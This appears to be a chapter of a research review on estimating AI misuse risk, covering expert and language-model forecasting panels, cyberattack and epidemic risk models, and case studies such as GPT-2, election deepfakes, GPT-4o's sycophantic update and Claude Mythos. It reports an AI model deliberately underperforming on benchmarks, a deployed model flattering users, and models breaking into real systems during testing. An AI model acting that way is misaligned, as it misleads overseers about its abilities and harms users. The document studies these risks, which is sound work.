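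A single mistaken assumption could explain both of the errors from 2025. Someone who believes that a model can outscore virologists only when it is also an excellent laboratory assistant will expect the high score to arrive late and to have a large effect. These two errors can partly cancel out. The first epidemic panel expected the capability too late and overestimated its effect, but its overall estimate of 0.3% matched that of the second panel, which made its forecasts after the capability had arrived. An assessor who corrected only the timing error would have multiplied the estimated risk by five.

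### Language models as experts

A large risk model may need hundreds of estimates, far more than a human panel can provide before each release. Lorenz and Fritz therefore ran Delphi studies with language models in place of human experts. They had the same model take five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and give an estimate with reasons in each. Another copy of the model summarised the answers without identifying which role gave them, and the model then revised its estimate in each role. Researchers can repeat the study whenever new evidence appears.

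Lorenz and Fritz first checked these panels on questions with known answers. They gave a panel the results of many AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, left out one agent and asked for its success rate. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other agents. The models did much worse when the researchers hid the agents' names, so their accuracy depended on prior information about each agent. They were also overconfident, since the ranges they gave contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

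In SaferAI's work, Murray and colleagues use language models as estimators because few people are expert in both AI and a given field of risk. They say they first compared the models' answers with those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz repeated two of SaferAI's human studies with their own panels. In the first study, cybersecurity experts estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with help from models of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's differed by 13. A second human panel's estimates differed from the first's by 17 points, so a language model can agree closely with one group of experts but not with another, and the comparison can't show which group is right.

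The second study was about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The language models came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts, such as the number of attackers. They also gave oddly low figures for the size of a ransom, and their written reasons showed why. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two to get $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. They could fix the faulty question and rerun the simulated panel in an afternoon, whereas with human experts they would have had to bring everyone back.

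Five roles played by one model are no substitute for five experts, however. In the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the summary. Estimates from the same role on two different models differed by 4.8 points, and still by 4.4 after the summary. Close agreement within one model's panel is therefore a misleading sign of confidence. Comparing models from several companies gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

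AI systems have also become good at ordinary forecasting. AFP reported that they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, a contest no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a separate Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals' lead had been 20 points. The questions in such contests are answered within months. Neither these contests nor the cybersecurity tasks test whether a language model can predict how much AI will help real people, which human experts got wrong in 2025. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking several models to forecast the results of the next trials before they are known.

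### Probabilities without a reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on probabilities that rest only on personal judgement. They contrast these with two other kinds of estimate. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and observation. Neither method is available for human extinction caused by AI. The forecasters Narayanan and Kapoor discuss disagreed widely, and their written reasons contained no model from which anyone could derive the figures.

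A forecaster with a good record on frequent events, such as elections, may still overstate the probability of rare disasters a hundredfold without anyone noticing. By the rule of three, it would take 1,000 years without a large human-caused epidemic to reject an annual risk of 0.3% with 95% confidence. The usual scoring methods hardly penalise a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.01%, because the event almost never happens in either case.

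Their objection is aimed at estimates of extinction risk, and it is weaker for the risks in this section. Epidemics have a reference class of sorts, since people have released pathogens by accident and on purpose before. The objection applies more strongly to the estimates by Saeri and colleagues, who say that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks and cite guidelines for dams. Engineers can partly base a dam's risk on the history of other dams, but there is no such history for a worldwide loss of democracy caused by AI. Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the definitions could push a risk above or below 10%.

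One reply is that refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement, because a developer that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable. Murray and colleagues argue that a figure at least lets others see where they disagree and check the prediction later. A phrase such as "a significant increase in risk" can hardly turn out to be false. The argument is strong for the laboratory trial, where the experts had forecast 27% and learned something when the result was 5%. It is weaker for a forecast that nobody will be able to check for centuries.

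Another reply is that a decision may not need an accurate number. Suppose that AI already lets half of all non-experts make influenza. Suppose also that blocking misuse and screening DNA orders would cost $500 million a year, and that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the annual risk of an epidemic by 0.05 percentage points. The institute's experts expected them to lower it by 0.85 points in this situation, so the measures would be worthwhile even if the experts had overestimated the effect by a factor of 17. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not object, since they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

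The same calculation can also show that expert opinion is no help. Suppose a release would bring benefits of $2 billion a year and double the risk of an epidemic. Before they learned the laboratory trial's results, the middle half of the forecasters put that risk between 0.005% and 1%, so the expected cost of doubling it ranges from $50 million to $10 billion a year. Forecasters with the lowest estimates would favour the release and those with the highest would oppose it, and a larger panel would probably not narrow the range. The forecasters' estimates did move closer together after they read the trial's results, so the developer might do better to pay for another trial than for another survey.

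## How is a scenario turned into a numerical estimate?

Analysts turn a scenario into a number by splitting it into factors, estimating each one and multiplying. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two ransomware attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. That makes 200 attacks, ten successes and $100 million of expected damage a year. If a new AI model draws in another 50 groups and raises the success rate to 8%, there are 300 attacks, 24 successes and $240 million of expected damage. The AI model therefore adds $140 million a year to the baseline risk.

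The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to justify the figures of 50 extra groups and 8%, and nobody can observe either one before the AI model is released. In December 2025, SaferAI published a six-step method for justifying such figures and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. They describe a cyberattack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Standard lists for each give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They keep combinations that have often occurred, add a few that AI might make newly possible, and drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence system. They admit that this favours familiar attacks over entirely new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, but they think new kinds will make up little of the risk over the next 12 months.

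Next they break each scenario into the four factors of the ransomware example: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They examine the chance of success in the most detail. A ransomware group might have a 20% chance of getting into a company's network, then a 50% chance of reaching the important files, and a 50% chance of locking them before anyone notices, which gives a 5% chance overall. If AI helps only with getting in, and raises that chance to 32%, the overall chance rises to 8%.

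Splitting a scenario into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where AI makes a difference, but it can also make the total less accurate. An expert who judges a whole attack can allow for routes that nobody has listed, while a detailed model omits them. Two experts may also picture different methods for the same step, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

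The third step is to estimate the baseline from incident reports, past cases and published rates, mostly from the years before attackers used AI widely. A specialist then reviews each model. To test this review, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This reviewer would therefore probably have caught other large errors, but might have missed smaller ones. Jackson and colleagues expect baselines to become harder to estimate as attackers come to use AI routinely, because there will be few recent attacks without it.

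The fourth step is to choose an indicator, something measurable that changes from one AI model to the next. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks, which anyone can run cheaply on a new AI model. They also considered trials with people and reports of real incidents, but trials are expensive and soon go out of date, and there are too few incident reports.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the factors. The researchers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts imagine an AI model that completes it and all easier ones at least nine times out of ten, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate, for example, a criminal group's chance of success with that model's help. If the estimates for the five tasks are 5%, 6%, 8%, 11% and 15%, the group's chance of success is 8% with a model that reliably does the third task but not the fourth.

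Producing such a scale can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Once it exists, a developer can look up a new AI model's score and get an estimate the same day. The sixth step is to combine the factors, along with the experts' uncertainty about each.

### From single values to ranges

The $240 million in the ransomware example suggests more precision than anyone could have. A more honest version gives each factor a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

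| Factor | Middle value | 90% range | Share of the total spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 150 | 100 to 225 | 4% |
| Attempts per group | 2 | 1 to 4 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 8% | 4% to 16% | 13% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $2 million to $50 million | 70% |

Multiplying the four lowest values gives $8 million a year, and multiplying the four highest gives $7.2 billion. But if the factors are independent, they will rarely all be at the same extreme. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each factor, with values near the middle more likely, and multiplying the four. One run might have 130 groups, 1.5 attempts each, a 10% success rate and $4 million per success, which gives $78 million. The next might have 170 groups, 2.5 attempts, 7% and $30 million, which gives about $890 million.

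After many thousands of runs, the median total is $240 million, and 90% of the totals lie between about $35 million and $1.65 billion. This assumes that each factor is as likely to be twice its middle value as half of it. The expected damage is the average of all the runs, about $480 million. It is higher than the median because a few totals are billions of dollars above the median, while none can be more than $240 million below it. Multiplying only the middle values would give $240 million, about half of the expected damage.

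Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the damage per success. Knowing the exact number of criminal groups would hardly change the range, which would be $36 million to $1.6 billion. Knowing the exact damage per success would narrow it to between $83 million and $690 million, so studying victims' losses would improve the estimate more than counting the groups.

Uncertainty about damage affects the comparison with the baseline much less than it affects either dollar figure, because in this example AI changes only the number of groups and their success rate. If each success costs $30 million instead of $10 million, both totals triple, but the risk with AI is still 2.4 times the risk without it.

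Murray and colleagues run their simulations in much the same way, but take all the values in a run from the same expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing answers from different experts would hide this connection.

Their ranges cover uncertainty about the average, which can be very different from the damage in a particular year. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $900 million, the average is about $10 million, and 24 successes a year give an expected $240 million. But in almost four years out of five the damage would be only $24 million, and in the rest it would be over $900 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

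### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the six steps to attackers at all five levels of a scale developed at RAND:

| Level | Largest operation the attacker can manage | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Tricking a company's staff by email |
| 2 | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords; breaking into networks and selling the access |
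| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large one |
| 4 | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Espionage against a state |

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time raised the total risk above the baseline. The risk was much higher still for an imagined AI system that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, since AI led to more attackers and more attempts in some scenarios and made attacks more successful or more damaging in others. AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing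 the final damage.

The evidence for these patterns is thin. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models. For the other eight, the researchers had language models play the experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 100%, but one expert can expect ten times as many attackers as another. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

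### An epidemic and a worm

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has published risk models with far fewer parts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from a hypothetical test result and uses past cases, expert estimates and base rates to estimate how it would change the risk of an epidemic. In the main scenario, AI increases the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

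These figures imply that an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty. The 10-point increase is an assumption. Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial, which tested some related skills in novices, found no increase, though it was too small to rule one out.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes GovAI's other model. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that made files unreadable around the world in 2017, did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. WannaCry could have been much worse, but a researcher found an accidental off switch in its code within hours.

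They conclude that the main bottleneck is what they call an elite exploit, which is code that takes control of a computer over a network, gains high-level permissions, requires no action by the victim and works on more than 10 million machines. The US National Security Agency had such an exploit, EternalBlue, for at least five years before a hacking group published it in April 2017. North Korea used it for WannaCry in May, and Russia used it for NotPetya in June. The speed suggests that the exploit was what the attackers had lacked, although Russian hackers had begun work on NotPetya the previous December.

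Many people would probably release a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers often did so, and some of their worms infected millions of computers. One of them, ILOVEYOU, took one person about two weeks to write. Security has improved since then, and Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each required at least a year's work at the skill level of state hackers.

The model gives each class of attacker a capability (the chance that it could launch a worm this year) and a willingness (the chance that at least one member would do so if able). Suppose individual hackers have a capability of 10% and a willingness of 50%, while states have a capability of 100% and a willingness of 5%. Each class then has a 5% chance of launching a worm, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If a worm would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage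 is $975 million a year. If AI raises the hackers' capability to 60%, the chance of a worm rises to 33.5% and the expected damage to $3.35 billion. The model counts only the first worm because nobody knows whether it would lead to better security or to imitators.

Halstead and Righetti filled in the real values using their own estimates and a small pilot survey. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts took part in the summer of 2025, but only four experts replied in a second round that winter. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

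Respondents had to imagine a study showing that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit by working alone and full-time for three months. They also had to assume the AI models were open-weight and had no safeguards. They estimated that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 such hackers, so thousands of people would gain the ability.

Under these conditions, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the baseline. Expected damage from all worms that year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion for the experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the superforecasters. The two groups gave fairly similar estimates of how much AI would multiply the risk, despite disagreeing about how large it was.

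The median respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared only months after the survey. An earlier Claude model had produced two working exploits for a set of known browser flaws in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. None of the exploits Anthropic has reported has all the features of an elite exploit, but Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would meet the survey's condition.

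### Would one direct question do as well?

Experts have to supply most of the factors in a risk model anyway, so asking them directly for the final figure may be simpler. Halstead and Righetti used both methods. Their risk model implied that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. The experts' direct answers, which covered all worms, implied an increase of $23 billion to $52 billion.

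The respondents' direct answers looked too high even for damage without AI. Large worms have caused an average of about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009, but the respondents' baseline was at least ten times that, which Halstead and Righetti call implausible. One likely reason is that respondents had to give probabilities for several sizes of loss, and few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one. The median answer for a loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion was about 0.1%, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected damage.

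A different direct question, about the baseline probability of a $10 billion worm, worked better. Halstead and Righetti combined the respondents' answers with their own range for the damage and got about $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters, both close to the historical average. Direct questions can therefore give sensible answers, but a small change in the question can change the result severalfold.

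Halstead and Righetti's main reply to the objection is that a risk model makes the reasoning behind an estimate visible. Their two groups roughly agreed on the total but disagreed about which attackers would cause it. They differed most on how willing states would be to attack and how capable criminal groups are. Asking only for the total would have hidden this disagreement, which developers need to know about because a safeguard that stops amateurs may not stop a state.

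Halstead and Righetti also asked the direct question because it is quicker to put to a large group and lets respondents allow for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. Agreement between the two methods is only modest support for either, since the same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same briefing.

The models also differ in how detailed they are. GovAI's worm model has about a dozen inputs, while one of SaferAI's can have dozens, each with several estimates. Research on forecasting suggests that splitting a question into parts sometimes improves the answer, but that simple models do at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. Data on AI misuse are scarce enough to favour the simpler kind, at least for estimating the total.

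### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can give a badly wrong estimate when the steps have a common cause. A Bayesian network can represent common causes. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its causes.

Suppose an attack has two steps, writing malicious software and hiding it from security programs, and there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is a strong hacker. An attacker succeeds at each step 80% of the time with a strong model's help and 20% of the time with a weak one's. Each step then has a 38% chance of success (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). Treating the steps as independent gives the whole attack a 14% chance (0.38 × 0.38). The network calculates the strong and weak cases separately and adds them, which gives 22% (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2).

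New evidence about one step can also change the network's estimates for other steps. Suppose investigators discover that an attacker has written working malicious software with the AI model's help. Such success is more likely with a strong model, so the probability that the model is strong rises from 30% to 63%. The chance of hiding the software then rises from 38% to 58%, even without new evidence about that step. If the steps were modeled as independent, it would have stayed at 38%.

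Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network to combine their factors, but leave out many of the possible links. For example, their model does not represent that more criminals would presumably try ransomware if it succeeded more often. They leave links out because the work of estimating them grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them.

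Jackson and colleagues describe another proposal, in which a network estimates whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a limit that would require action, such as a pause in deployment. The network includes both attacks and defences, but a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### Benchmarks, defenders and shared errors

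SaferAI examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected many of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for grading. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench of 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to report. Neither tests whether an AI model can deceive someone, yet several of the nine attacks begin with a deceptive email. Murray and colleagues therefore had to assume that skill at the benchmark tasks gives some indication of skill at deception, which they consider a limitation of their models.

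Benchmarks also become less useful as AI models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60% before the end of the year. Once models can do every task, the benchmark can't measure further improvement, and the experts have to start again with harder tasks.

Most current risk models also assume that defences do not improve. In the ransomware example, if companies used AI to repair their networks and cut the attackers' success rate from 8% to 4%, the expected damage would fall from $240 million to $120 million, only a little above the baseline. GovAI's worm model does not account for better defences either. Halstead and Righetti think the risk would rise for between two weeks and three months after the release of a more capable AI model, because attackers can act at once while many users are slow to install fixes. After that,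 the risk could rise or fall, since software companies could use the same AI to find flaws before selling their products.

A model underestimates the risk if it leaves out scenarios and may overestimate it if it ignores better defences, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding time and defenders' reactions to the models, or simulating attackers and defenders individually, but both approaches require more estimates. The alternative is to keep the models simple and replace them often, but specialists doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

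Errors that affect several factors at once distort an estimate the most. If the four factors in the ransomware example always rose and fell together, the median would still be $240 million, but the 90% range would stretch from $8 million to $7.2 billion. The average would rise from about $480 million to $2 billion.

Murray and colleagues identify an error that could affect every estimate in every risk model. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the AI model deliberately does badly, its benchmark score will be too low, and so will every factor that depends on the score. They expect that if a risk model included this possibility, its results would depend on it more than on anything else. Adding more factors or experts would not help, because they would all start from the same faulty score.

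### Checking a model of something that has not happened

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. Jackson and colleagues report that a workshop of 22 specialists did not resolve this problem but identified some partial checks.

The time needed to check an estimate directly depends on the probability. If the experts' 41% estimate for a $10 billion worm were correct every year, the chance of six years without one would be only 4%, so six such years would be strong evidence against the estimate. For GovAI's 1% annual risk of an epidemic, similar evidence would require about 300 years without one, by the rule of three. Neither check is realistic, because the AI models and the defences will have changed many times before it is complete.

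Researchers can test single steps much sooner. In the ransomware example, a randomised trial could test the claim that AI raises the chance of getting into a network from 20% to 32%. With about 210 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such trials before the results are known. A wrong prediction would show which step needs correcting. Even a correct prediction would leave the estimated number of attackers untested, because a trial with volunteers can't measure how many criminals would attempt an attack.

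Records of real attacks could help test these estimates. One of SaferAI's models predicts that professional criminals will carry out many more "double extortion" attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them, once AI models can do every task in BountyBench. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. Proving that AI caused it will be harder, because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time. Jackson and colleagues add that public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether AI was involved, and that estimates of damage differ widely between sources.

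Other checks need no new data. An analyst can vary each factor across its plausible range to see whether the conclusion changes, or repeat the exercise with different experts to see whether the same factors matter most. SaferAI ran a similar check with simulated experts, whose estimates of an AI model's effect differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on whether they started from the model's Cybench or BountyBench score. Such results show that a method is consistent, but not that its estimates are correct.

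The workshop also favoured building several models with different structures, as weather forecasters do. Suppose yearly damage is $200 million in one model and $2 billion in another, but in both, faster software repairs would reduce it more than any other measure. A company could prioritise faster repairs without knowing which total is right. A regulator with a $1 billion limit on damage would need to know, because one total is below the limit and the other is above it.

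Finally, Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a list of every assumption in a model, with the evidence for it, and revising the model when an important assumption fails instead of waiting for a fixed date. An assumption can fail within months, as the worm survey shows. AI models were still poor at writing exploits when the last respondents replied in January 2026, but that was no longer true by April.

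## Which AI harms were foreseen, and which were found only in use?

In most of the best-known cases, somebody foresaw the general kind of harm but was wrong about when it would happen, what form it would take or who would cause it. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would misuse the language model GPT-2, but it found clear cases of misuse only years later, with stronger models. In 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Researchers had already described this fault, but OpenAI had no release test for it. In 2026 several companies' models broke into real computer systems while testers were still examining the models.

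### How to score a warning

To judge a warning fairly, a reader needs to know what somebody said before the release, how specific it was, whether it included a probability or a date, and what observers found later. Like a question in an expert survey, the warning must be worded so that people can later determine whether it came true, unlike "AI could be misused."

Forecasters often score a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

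The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses terms with fixed probability ranges in its forecasts. "Unlikely" means 25% to 35%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. Most of the other warnings in the five cases below come with no probability, so a reader can compare them with events but cannot calculate a score.

Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of what they expected. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the visits were. Afterward, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A scorer should therefore work from documents written before the release.

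Memorable cases give a misleading picture of how often warnings come true. Suppose experts issue 200 warnings and 20 come true. If journalists write about all 20 but only ten of the 180 false alarms, readers will think that two warnings in three come true, when only one in ten does. The five cases here are all well known, so they cannot show how often warnings about AI are right, and are more useful for learning how warnings go wrong.

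### GPT-2 and the misuse that came late

GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of plausible text. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it worried that people would use the larger ones to produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. In a paper that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI said that releasing the versions one at a time would let it study the smaller ones before deciding about the larger ones. It released a half-size version in August and the full model in November.

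The warning specified the kinds of misuse but included no probability or date. After nine months, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), but OpenAI had found no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained the model further to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which proved that extremists could do the same but did not show that any had. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version, so releasing the full model after the half-size one seemed to add little risk.

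According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers had called OpenAI's original decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Nine months with little sign of misuse could not settle the argument, because there were several possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest propagandists, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

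OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely if such models wrote more reliably and coherently, which they soon did. In May 2024 the company reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that were using its newer models, though none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result. The 2019 warning would have looked like a false alarm after nine months. After five years, it looked partly right about the form of the misuse, much too early about the date, and probably too pessimistic about the effect.

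### Deepfakes in elections

A deepfake is a realistic but false image or recording of a real person, made with AI. Warnings about political deepfakes were common before the 2024 elections in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected advances in AI to "enable and enhance" existing disinformation around the next British general election, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Neither organisation gave a probability that deepfakes would change an election result.

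In January 2024, a political consultant commissioned phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 16 AI fakes that spread widely during the UK general election and 11 in the European and French elections of that summer. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and concluded that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

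These studies are evidence that deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but they are weaker evidence that the fakes had no effect. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would not detect a fake that swayed one voter in a hundred. Researchers can also count only the fakes that somebody notices, so they miss many that people share in private chats. The NCSC's more modest warning was right, but a handful of fakes was enough to confirm it.

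AI-made advertising then spread during the US midterm elections of November 2026. Many earlier warnings were about hostile outsiders secretly deceiving voters, whereas campaigns and their supporters buy advertisements to promote their own side. An AI-made advertisement may contain a fabricated speech, or it may only use AI to save the cost of a film crew, so the number of these advertisements does not measure deception. Their spread does show that an assessor who treated 2024 as the final result would have stopped watching too soon.

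### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

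OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The update generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A small group of users tried the new version, and their ratings and choices suggested that they liked it.

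A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. Users often enjoy agreement, so a model can win a comparison because it flatters them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model more flattering.

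OpenAI's expert testers came closest to finding the model's sycophancy. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the complaints were mostly about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, considers this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI put numerical results ahead of the judgement of people who had talked to the model.

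Hindsight makes the testers' unease look more informative than it may have been. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about four of the five faulty ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only 17% of the updates that worried them would be faulty. Following up all 23 would still make sense if a few more days of testing would do little harm compared with a bad release. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about harmless updates.

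Researchers had foreseen the fault. In 2023 a team at Anthropic reported that several companies' AI assistants were sycophantic and that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and was studying emotional reliance, but its release tests covered neither. Nobody had predicted that this particular update would cause trouble. OpenAI learned from use that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had seen a year earlier.

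Evidence on emotional dependence has grown, but it is hard to interpret. In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected to losing the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

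In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. The estimate does not show how many of them would have been better off without ChatGPT. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.4 showed that emotional reliance was still hard to forecast in 2026.

### Cyberattacks and the models behind them

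In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. The form of the harm was clear, but the warning included no date or probability.

People disagreed about how large the danger was. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In May 2026, Insurance Journal published *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, but the article also quoted someone who said that the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier ones, which makes it easier for beginners to use.

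Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about 15 benchmarks in June and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding them. Twenty-one organisations, including users of Mythos, recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws in May as in a typical month of 2025. But they were also spending much more on the search, and Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

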